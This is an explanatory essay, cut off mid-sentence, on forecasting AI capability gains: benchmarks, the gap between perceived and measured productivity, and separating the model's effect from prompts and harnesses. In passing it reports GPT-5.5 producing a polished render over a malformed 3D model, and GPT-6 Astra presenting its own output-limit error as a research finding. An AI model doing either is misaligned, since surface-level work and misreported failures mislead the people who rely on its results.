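# Extrapolating perceived gains in AI capability and the base-rate problem in progress forecasts

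## From a noticed improvement to a forecast

Many people who use AI systems at work can name a task that the systems failed at a year ago and can do now. They often infer that the systems will improve about as much in the next year as they did in the last. Professional forecasters reason similarly, using charts and fitted curves. This inference depends on separate claims about measurement, cause and history, and someone can be right about one and wrong about another.

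A hypothetical programmer keeps a list of 20 tasks from her own work, such as tracing a bug or moving a module to a new library. In December 2025, her AI set-up solves 5 of them. In December 2026, with a newer model, rewritten prompts and a better harness, it solves 15. She expects a similar jump by December 2027.

Her set-up has four parts. The model is the trained AI system itself. The prompt is the instructions and context she gives the model, and the same model will respond differently to a vague prompt and a detailed one. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Her workflow covers which tasks she hands over, how she splits them up, and how carefully she checks the results. All four can change within a year, and her list records only their combined effect.

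The list is a small benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A driving test is similar, since examiners mark every candidate on the same manoeuvres using the same sheet. The rule matters as much as the tasks, because she will get a higher score if she counts a task as solved once the code runs than if she counts only code she would accept without edits.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

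Some published scores rose just as steeply over the same period. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from 3D design to data analysis. Its main score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 41.3%, and the previous version scored 17.9%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

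Mathematics had advanced even further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from around the start of September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release, Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every line.

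AI models did less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the programmer's reasoning runs like this:

1. The gain is real: her set-up can do more of her work than it could a year ago. This is false if the ten extra successes came from lucky runs, softer marking or answers that only look right.
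2. The model caused the gain. This is false if the 2025 model, with the 2026 prompts and harness, would also have solved about 15.
3. The scale makes this year's step comparable with next year's. This is false if the five unsolved tasks are much harder than the ten that the set-up has just learned to do.
4. The trend is of a kind that continues. This is false if whatever produced the gain was a one-off, or is running out.
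5. Therefore she should expect a similar gain by December 2027.

If a premise fails, she loses her reason for the forecast, but next year's gain may still be as large as she expects, or larger. If most of the improvement she noticed came from the harness, for example, she no longer has a reason to expect models to improve as much again. But harnesses may well keep improving, so she could still be right that her set-up will solve more.

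She also needs to define "similar" before anyone can score her forecast. A gain of ten more tasks is impossible, because the set-up already completes 15 of the 20. If she means that the set-up will again eliminate two thirds of its failures, as it did when they fell from 15 to 5, she should expect it to complete about 18 tasks.

People also reason this way in public, about much larger matters than one programmer's list. The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes how people read the chart, and quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In November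 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year if the recent speed-up in AI research compounds. But forecasters can also be too cautious about trends. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a January forecast, built partly on METR's trend, that already looked much too low by early March.

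### How the premises meet real cases

A model can seem to have improved because its output looks right. One Remote Labor Index project requires a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an attractive render with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. Someone who opened only the render might have counted the project as a success. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its pass rate matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. On GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it inflated the scores of the newest ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

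Luck can also mislead a programmer who tries each of her tasks only once, because she cannot tell a reliable success from a lucky one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times.

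Finding the cause is harder because several things tend to change at once. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, a blog post about an AI agent built for personal use, Jozefiak (2026) recalls three moments in twelve months when a model came as a shock. The earliest was "Claude Code with Opus 4.6", which combines a harness and a model. Jozefiak then went from using AI to building an agent that works overnight, so the workflow changed as well. The shock was presumably genuine, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.6.

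Careful evaluators also have trouble separating a model's gains from changes in its setup. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4.17% to 15.8% when the Center for AI Safety tested Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than the 5.2 version. The lower score belongs to Opus 4.6 in the Claude Cowork harness. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code with an added tool for operating a desktop computer, up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $150, and a second agent that reviewed each draft and sent it back for revision. The Center says this review loop improves results. The two scores therefore compare combinations of model and setup. Opus 4.8 provides a better comparison because it also ran in Claude Code, and it scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's score. This suggests that the model itself contributed to the gain, but Opus 4.8 had a budget of only $50 and Fable 5 costs more per unit of text, so it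 is unclear how much work each budget paid for.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a cleaner test of the surrounding software's effect, in which METR ran five models on the same tasks in two testing systems. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the older system, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness and the prompts. The effect was modest, and most of the change in METR's published estimates that month came from new tasks and random variation between runs.

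In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work. They scored models against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then treated those failures as a finding about the models being tested.

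The same project dropped a basic chart-making task from its list because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing solved tasks is reasonable, but it changes the scale because the list gets harder over time. The programmer's list keeps them, so it fills up with solved tasks instead. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat.

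Whether a trend will continue can be a different question for each task, even within one person's job. The nearest real relative of the programmer's list is an exercise that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, carried out for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three work tasks in early 2026, and the AI systems failed all three. Each then got a dated forecast:

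| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site ran, with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, with so many errors that a rewrite was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two publishing platforms | The main text arrived on one platform, with made-up footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

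Ho could base the website forecast on METR's trend, because the job was a fairly well-defined piece of software. For the article, Ho had no clear trend to extend and relied on what the piece openly calls "vibes-based forecasting". Writing had improved a great deal, but good writing is hard to score, and Ho expected AI companies to put more effort into lucrative work such as coding. Ho also pointed out that some heavier users might get much more out of the same models, so the forecast's starting point depended partly on who did the test.

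### Why a base rate is hard to find

One way to judge whether a trend will continue is to ask how often similar trends have continued. The past cases that someone treats as similar form a reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred within it. Suppose a couple planning a new kitchen ask ten neighbours about theirs and learn that seven of the jobs overran, a base rate of 70%. Four of the ten hired the builder the couple have in mind, and only one of those jobs overran, a base rate of 25%. Both figures are correct, but the couple still have to decide which reference class best fits their own kitchen.

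Forecasting is easier for a car insurer, which has records of many drivers whose accidents are mostly unrelated. AI is one technology with one history, and its models are poor substitutes for separate cases. Companies build each new model on what they learned from the last one, and competitors adopt each other's methods, so five models that improve in the same year may have improved for the same reason.

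The record is also short. METR's estimates start with models from 2019, and its January 2026 revision covered 14 models. The programmer has only two measurements, which give one yearly change.

She could compare the improvement she noticed with earlier yearly gains on coding benchmarks, the progress of chess programs, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, or other tools in her trade that seemed to improve quickly while people were still learning to use them. Coding benchmarks are closest to her own tasks, but they cover only a few years, all from the same boom. The data on chips go back decades, but money and engineers probably flowed into that industry more evenly than they have into AI. Famous trends are also a skewed sample, because trends that end after two years seldom get a name.

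She also has to decide whether she is counting any further gain the following year or only one as large as the last. A gain that matches the last one is also a further gain, so in any reference class the base rate for a matching gain cannot be higher than the base rate for any further gain, and it may be a good deal lower.

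## Improvement as users notice it and as tests measure it

A perceived gain is the improvement a user believes has happened, based on experience. A measured gain is an increase in a benchmark score, such as the ten extra tasks on the programmer's list. Without the list, she would have only her impression of how much the AI improved that year, which could easily be larger or smaller than the measured gain.

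### How impressions go wrong

She would probably best remember the failures that annoyed her most. Suppose three tasks from 2025 each wasted an afternoon, and her 2026 set-up solves all three. She may conclude that it now does everything it used to get wrong, although it still can't do five of the 15 tasks that failed before.

A user who retries only the tasks that failed can also see progress where there is none, even if she remembers every earlier result. Suppose her model solves each of ten tasks about half the time. If she tries each task once, about five will fail. If she retries those five a year later with the same model, two or three will succeed, which looks like progress. To notice that about as many of the earlier successes now fail, she would have to retry those too.

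Users also shift towards work that AI does well. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR illustrates the difference with academics who start making small websites. If a website fills a tenth of the working week and would take 30 times as long without AI, the week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. That is a speed-up of 3.9x, even if the website has little value. METR guesses that Anthropic's surveys of its own staff overstate gains for this reason.

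It is harder to show that people mistake saved effort for saved time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take under five minutes unaided, such as adding two numbers. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The first group predicted an average saving of 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. People who used the chatbot did report less mental effort, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. Anyone who judged the chatbot by how the work felt would therefore have noticed a benefit, even though it saved little or no time.

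Experienced users may distinguish effort from time saved better than this. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, found almost no correlation between mental load and reported hours saved (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation). If these users were inferring time saved from how easy the work felt, the two answers should have been more strongly correlated.

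Users can miss progress too. If the programmer had listed only quick bug fixes, her set-up might have solved all 20 in both 2025 and 2026, and she would have seen no change. METR has this problem on a larger scale. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of test tasks as nearly saturated. Tasks that are far too hard also hide progress. In Hong's test of office work, someone who recorded only whether each model met Epoch's standard would have written "no" six times, even for the two models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

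### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

People can also be wrong about how much AI is helping them while they use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They had contributed to those projects for five years on average.

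Each developer listed real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour.

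The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged what AI would change. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues class the evidence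 for that explanation as unclear.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025, among developers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues thought that this familiarity and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and that AI might well speed up work on small new projects. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39% longer. The trial is poor evidence about how useful AI was by December 2026, though it remains good evidence that competent people can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

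### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect.

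The bigger problem was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so their absence lowered the estimated speed-up. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which likely made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

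METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown. Because enthusiasm for AI had made the experiment less reliable, METR decided to redesign it. The options it listed included shorter and better-paid experiments, assigning people rather than individual tasks to the no-AI condition, and giving everyone the same task.

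METR tried a version of the last idea in November 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Nobody had to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit, so this design avoids the follow-up's main problems. It also compares a newer model with an older one, which is closer to the programmer's question than comparing AI with no AI. But this was a pilot with a single task, and its result may not carry over to other work.

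### Other comparisons of belief and measurement

Users sometimes underestimate AI's help. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews a trial in which programmers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to build a simple web server. They finished 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. The trial's confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right. The task was small and clearly specified, unlike most of the work in METR's trial.

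Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their clinical notes. Most (86.5%) believed they now spent less time on documentation, but a physician's belief did not predict whether the records showed a reduction. Even if a group is right that AI saves time on average, its members may be unable to tell who is benefiting.

In other studies, it is unclear whether the users or the measurements were wrong. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites research at a Norwegian public-sector IT organisation, where developers felt more productive but their activity in 703 code repositories did not rise significantly. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found closer agreement between perceptions and measurements. In its survey, 82.3% of developers reported higher productivity, and logs showed that AI users' typing grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But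 a developer can type more without getting more done, or solve a hard problem with a very small change.

A user may also judge correctly how much AI helps her own work but misjudge its effect on the firm. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, where colleagues took longer to check changes and sent more of them back. A developer in such a firm could truthfully report that she writes code much faster, even though customers see little difference.

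### Wrong about the level or wrong about the rate

All of these comparisons concern how useful AI is at one time, or the difference between having AI and not having it. The programmer's forecast depends on how fast that usefulness grows, and she can get this rate right even if she misjudges how useful AI is now. Suppose she always believes her speed-up is 1.5 times what it really is. If the true figure rises from 1x to 1.5x, she will believe it rose from 1.5x to 2.25x. Both are increases of 50%, so her estimate of the growth is correct.

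A forecast based on a user's estimates becomes less accurate when her error changes from year to year. Suppose the true gain is from 1x in 2025 to 1.5x in 2026. If she had no bias in 2025 but overestimated by half in 2026, she would see a jump from 1x to 2.25x. If she overestimated by half in 2025 but had no bias in 2026, she would see 1.5x in both years and think nothing had improved.

To measure this kind of error, researchers would need to record both beliefs and results from the same people on at least two dates. No published study appears to have done so. When METR wrote up its survey in May 2026, it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. That trial covered a single period. Ten of the developers returned for the follow-up, but METR did not publish an average of their later beliefs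 to compare with the original 20%. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice but tracked only their perceptions.

METR's survey records what people believe about the rate of improvement. Asked how much AI multiplied the value of their work, the median respondent said 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. That is a rise of 54% followed by one of 25%, so respondents expected growth to slow. METR notes that the 1.3x is broadly consistent with what the developers in its 2025 trial believed at the time, but those developers were actually slower with AI. If the survey's respondents also overestimated AI's value in 2025, and 2x is about right for 2026, then AI's usefulness has grown faster than they think, but if 2x is even more inflated than 1.3x was, it has grown more slowly.

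The error may change, but the limited evidence points in different directions. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with a chatbot and others to do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot were then more likely to believe that it would save time on easy tasks, where it actually added about ten seconds. They also chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, against 27.7% in the other group. If the same thing happens over months, part of the progress users perceive will be their own growing confidence. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey, and METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more cautious.

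### How much chance there is in a list of 20

A written list removes the problem of memory, but 20 tasks are still a small sample of a programmer's work. A 95% Wilson interval shows how much this matters. For an observed success rate *p̂* on *n* tasks, it contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 5 successes out of 20, the interval runs from about 11% to 47%. For 15 out of 20, it runs from 53% to 89%. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If the programmer treats the two years as independent samples and combines the intervals by a standard method (Newcombe's), the gain could be anywhere from 19 to 70 percentage points, or roughly 4 to 14 tasks out of 20, and a forecast of "a similar gain" is at least as uncertain.

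Smaller changes are even harder to detect. If she had gone from 12 solved tasks to 15, the interval for the earlier score would have been 39% to 78%, which overlaps heavily with the later one. She might well have noticed the three extra successes and felt that the new model was better, but 20 tasks would have been too few to confirm it. Quadrupling the list to 80 tasks would roughly halve the width of the interval, so a 75% success rate would give a range of 65% to 83%.

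### Keeping a record that can be checked

Before she tries a new model, the programmer needs to fix her set of tasks and save the starting files, the exact request and the rule for counting each task as solved. She should include some tasks that her current set-up can't solve, so that new models don't quickly solve the whole list, and keep the ones it already solves, so that she can notice if performance gets worse. By running each task several times, she can see which successes are reliable, although she learns less about her work as a whole from ten runs of one task than from one run each of ten different tasks.

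If she also wants to know how much time AI saves her, she can use the method in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026), a guide for software teams based partly on METR's trial. Shore recommends estimating each task before knowing whether AI will be allowed, since people give lower estimates when they expect its help, and then assigning the task at random. Tasks with and without AI should alternate over the same period, so that other improvements in how people work affect both. If she did this each year and wrote down her guess of the time saved before adding up the times, she could see whether her error was growing or shrinking.

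She should also save every output, including the failures. Her standards may change over a year, so a score of 5 out of 20 from 2025 may not be comparable with a score she gives now. With the outputs saved, she can mark both years' work in one sitting, in random order, with the dates and model names removed. If she still recognises the newer model by its style, she can ask a colleague to do the marking.

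## Separating the model's contribution from prompts, tools and workflow

Chance is unlikely to explain the programmer's whole jump from 5 solved tasks to 15, but she still doesn't know how much of it came from the new model. To find out, she has to compare her results with what they would have been if only the model had changed.

Her score depends on the model (*M*), the prompt (*P*), the harness (*H*), her workflow (*W*) and the computing budget (*B*), which is how much computation she lets the system use on each task. If *f* is the share of tasks solved, the model gain is

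*f*(*M*₁, *P*, *H*, *W*, *B*) − *f*(*M*₀, *P*, *H*, *W*, *B*),

where *M*₀ is the old model and *M*₁ the new one. Everything else has to be the same in both terms. But the formula doesn't settle whether "the same" means last year's prompts and harness or this year's, and the choice can change the answer.

### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose the programmer can still run the old model, and that she saved last year's prompts and harness. She treats everything apart from the model as one set-up and tries her 20 tasks in all four combinations:

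| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% (5 tasks) | 40% (8 tasks) |
| New model | 50% (10 tasks) | 75% (15 tasks) |

If she changes the model first, her score rises from 25% to 50%, so the model gets credit for 25 points and the set-up for the other 25. If she changes the set-up first, the set-up gets credit for 15 points and the model for the other 35. Both calculations use the same four scores and add up to the same 50-point gain.

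They disagree because each improvement increases the effect of the other. The new model adds 25 points in the old set-up and 35 in the new one, a 10-point interaction (75 − 50 − 40 + 25 = 10). This might happen if the new harness lets the model run her tests, and only the new model can understand the error messages.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages the credit over every possible order of the changes. It gives the model (25 + 35) / 2 = 30 points and the set-up the remaining 20. This splits the interaction evenly, but the four scores don't require an even split. The interaction exists only because both the model and the set-up changed, so no measurement can determine which of them it belongs to.

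So the programmer should choose the figure that fits her question. Switching models last December and leaving the rest alone would have gained her 25 points, while going back to the old model today would lose her 35. The 30-point figure is a reasonable summary when she has no particular decision in mind.

Her list of 20 tasks is too short to measure the interaction well. If she treats the four scores as independent samples, the 95% margin on the 10-point interaction is about 41 points either way, and she would need roughly 330 tasks in each combination to reduce it to 10. Using the same tasks in every combination helps, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out, but 20 tasks will still leave her unsure whether there is any interaction. Splitting the set-up into its four parts would make this harder, since the model and the four parts can each be old or new, which gives 32 combinations.

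### How much users' prompts contribute

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani et al., 2026) ran this kind of comparison with real users to study the upgrade from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 image generator to DALL-E 3.

In a December 2023 experiment, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 target images by writing prompts. They had 25 minutes, had to submit at least ten prompts, and could triple their $4 fee if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model without revealing which one. To score a prompt, they generated ten images from it and used a neural network to measure how closely each resembled the target.

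People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on this similarity scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap widened as they went on, although nobody had told them what their model could do.

Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Scores rose by 0.0084, or 51% of the full difference. The people who wrote these prompts had never used the newer model, so the improvement must have come from the model. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts scored another 0.0079 higher on that model, and the researchers attribute this rest of the gain to people adapting their prompts.

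In the reverse swap, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not do measurably better on DALL-E 2 than prompts written for DALL-E 2. The finding that prompts account for "half" of the gain therefore depends on changing the model first. If the prompts change first, they contribute almost nothing, and the model accounts for nearly all of the gain. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, attributes about three quarters of the gain to the model. Most of what the better prompts added came from their interaction with the model, since longer descriptions helped only when the model could follow them.

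In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, another 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs instead of copying a target. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. A small language model compared almost 21 million pairs of logos, and a statistical method turned the wins and losses into a quality score. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.57 standard deviations higher. They again wrote prompts about a quarter longer, but this time 92.7% of the gain came from the model and 7.2% from the prompts, a share too small to distinguish from zero.

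Perhaps extra detail helps less when many different logos would satisfy the client. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. When Jahani and colleagues asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs, the judges often disagreed so much that their ratings couldn't be used to check the language model's.

In both experiments, a third group used DALL-E 3 with its software interface's default setting, under which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. The users didn't know about the rewriting. In the copying task, it removed 58% of the upgrade's benefit, apparently because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target image. In the logo task, it increased the benefit by 3.2%, which could easily be due to chance. The rewriting step is part of the harness, and a tester who left it on in the copying task would have greatly underestimated DALL-E 3's improvement over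 the earlier model.

Better models can also lead people to put in less effort. Jahani and colleagues describe quality as 1 − e^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort put into prompting. If each unit of effort subtracts *k* from the value of the result to the user, the best amount of effort is ln(*θs*/*k*)/(*θs*), which falls as the model improves when *k* is small enough. For example, with *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.01, doubling *θ* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best effort from 7.8 units to 4.6. Judging by the length of their prompts, the participants seem to have put more effort into prompting the better model, but they were competing for a bonus. A programmer who starts giving a new model one-line instructions, because they usually work, would see less improvement than the model could provide.

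Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, attributes a much larger share to prompts. Lin took 1,000 prompts written for version 3 of Midjourney, another image generator, and 1,000 written for version 4, paired them by similarity, and ran each on both versions. A language model described the resulting images, and Lin measured how the descriptions shifted between old prompts on the old version and new prompts on the new version. Changing only the prompts accounted for 73% of the shift, changing only the model for 20%, and the interaction between the two for 7%.

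These percentages measure how much the content of the images changed, not how much the images improved. The paired prompts also came from separate pieces of work, so they often asked for somewhat different pictures. If version 4 had been identical to version 3, this method would have attributed 100% of the shift to prompts. Lin's data on word choice are better evidence of adaptation, because they follow the same users before and after the upgrade. Users added words about colour and photography, which version 4 handled better, and dropped words like "realistic" because it produced realistic images without them.

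It is unclear how far these findings apply to programming. Jahani and colleagues put writing code for a specific problem in the same class as copying an image, because both have a definite goal, so prompts probably matter for the programmer's list too. But the image models in the experiments handled each prompt separately, while a coding agent can read her files, run the tests and fix its own mistakes, which may make up for a vague prompt. However, a software project has many requirements that nobody has written down, and a prompt that spells them out could help more than a longer description of a picture does. The experiments' method is easier to apply to programming than their percentages, because the programmer can replay her old prompts on the new model if she has saved them.

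### The same model in different harnesses

Harnesses have produced larger and stranger effects. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a project that runs many models through the same tests, and one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The project's standard harness for this was CORE-Agent. In December 2025 the team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which compares that harness with Anthropic's own:

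| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 points |

The two Opus models allow a two-by-two comparison of model and harness. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent lowered the score by 9 points, as did moving Opus 4.1 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. Making both changes raised it by 27. The interaction is about 44 points, larger than the whole gain. The Shapley value assigns 13 points each to model and harness, which hides that either change alone lowered the score. Each 9-point loss amounts to four tasks out of 45 in single runs and may be chance, but the 36-point gain from adding the second change to the first is too large to be chance.

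The results for the two Sonnet models were more like the programmer's example. The newer model scored 11 points higher in CORE-Agent and 16 points higher in Claude Code.

The scoring also changed. While checking Opus 4.5's answers in Claude Code, the team found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected several of them. Correcting these errors and removing one impossible task raised the score from 78% to 95%. The difference between that 95% and Opus 4.1's uncorrected 51% therefore reflects a change in scoring as well as changes in model and harness.

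SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, allows a broader comparison because many teams have submitted results with the same models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best and worst harness for the same model were typically 15.6 percentage points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores spanned 29.8 points across nine harnesses, while the top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard spanned only 8.8. In six of the nine cases that Liu and colleagues could test, the advantage of one harness over another depended significantly on the model, and sometimes the better harness for one model was the worse one for another.

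These teams chose their own models and put in different amounts of work, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the harness. A harness can also change a lot while keeping the same name. One team submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times under one harness name and solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test and published the predictions in advance. Five models each attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in three harnesses. One harness alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Excluding runs ruined by a software fault widened the gap to 28 points. The harnesses also had different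 web tools, so the gap may not be due entirely to their control loops.

The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across harnesses on the harder questions, but Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, was more sensitive to the harness than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

Small tests can exaggerate differences between harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 4 out of 15 tasks on a simulated customer service benchmark. But chance alone could move the score in a single trial by about 2 tasks.

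Other comparisons found little or no effect. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. These gaps of about 5 and 3 points are not much larger than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher when each model used its own company's harness, but Fable 5 scored slightly higher when both used Terminus 2, so these results don't show which model is better.

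METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is the best evidence against a large harness effect. It found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's default harnesses for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This counts against a later post on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which argues that much of the recent progress in real-world use came from the two products, and that METR's chart misses this progress because METR uses its own harness.

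Opus 4.5 almost doubled its score on CORE-Bench when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. The most likely reason for the contrast with METR's result is that METR's harness already suited the model and CORE-Agent didn't. A new harness adds little for someone who already has a good one, but for someone who spent 2025 pasting code into a chat window, moving to an agent that edits files and runs tests could have felt like a big improvement in the model. METR's comparison didn't measure the effect of that change.

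### Why a longer list of tasks doesn't help

The programmer might hope to separate model from harness by adding more tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why this has limited value. They analysed almost 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated how reliably its benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, the reliability is

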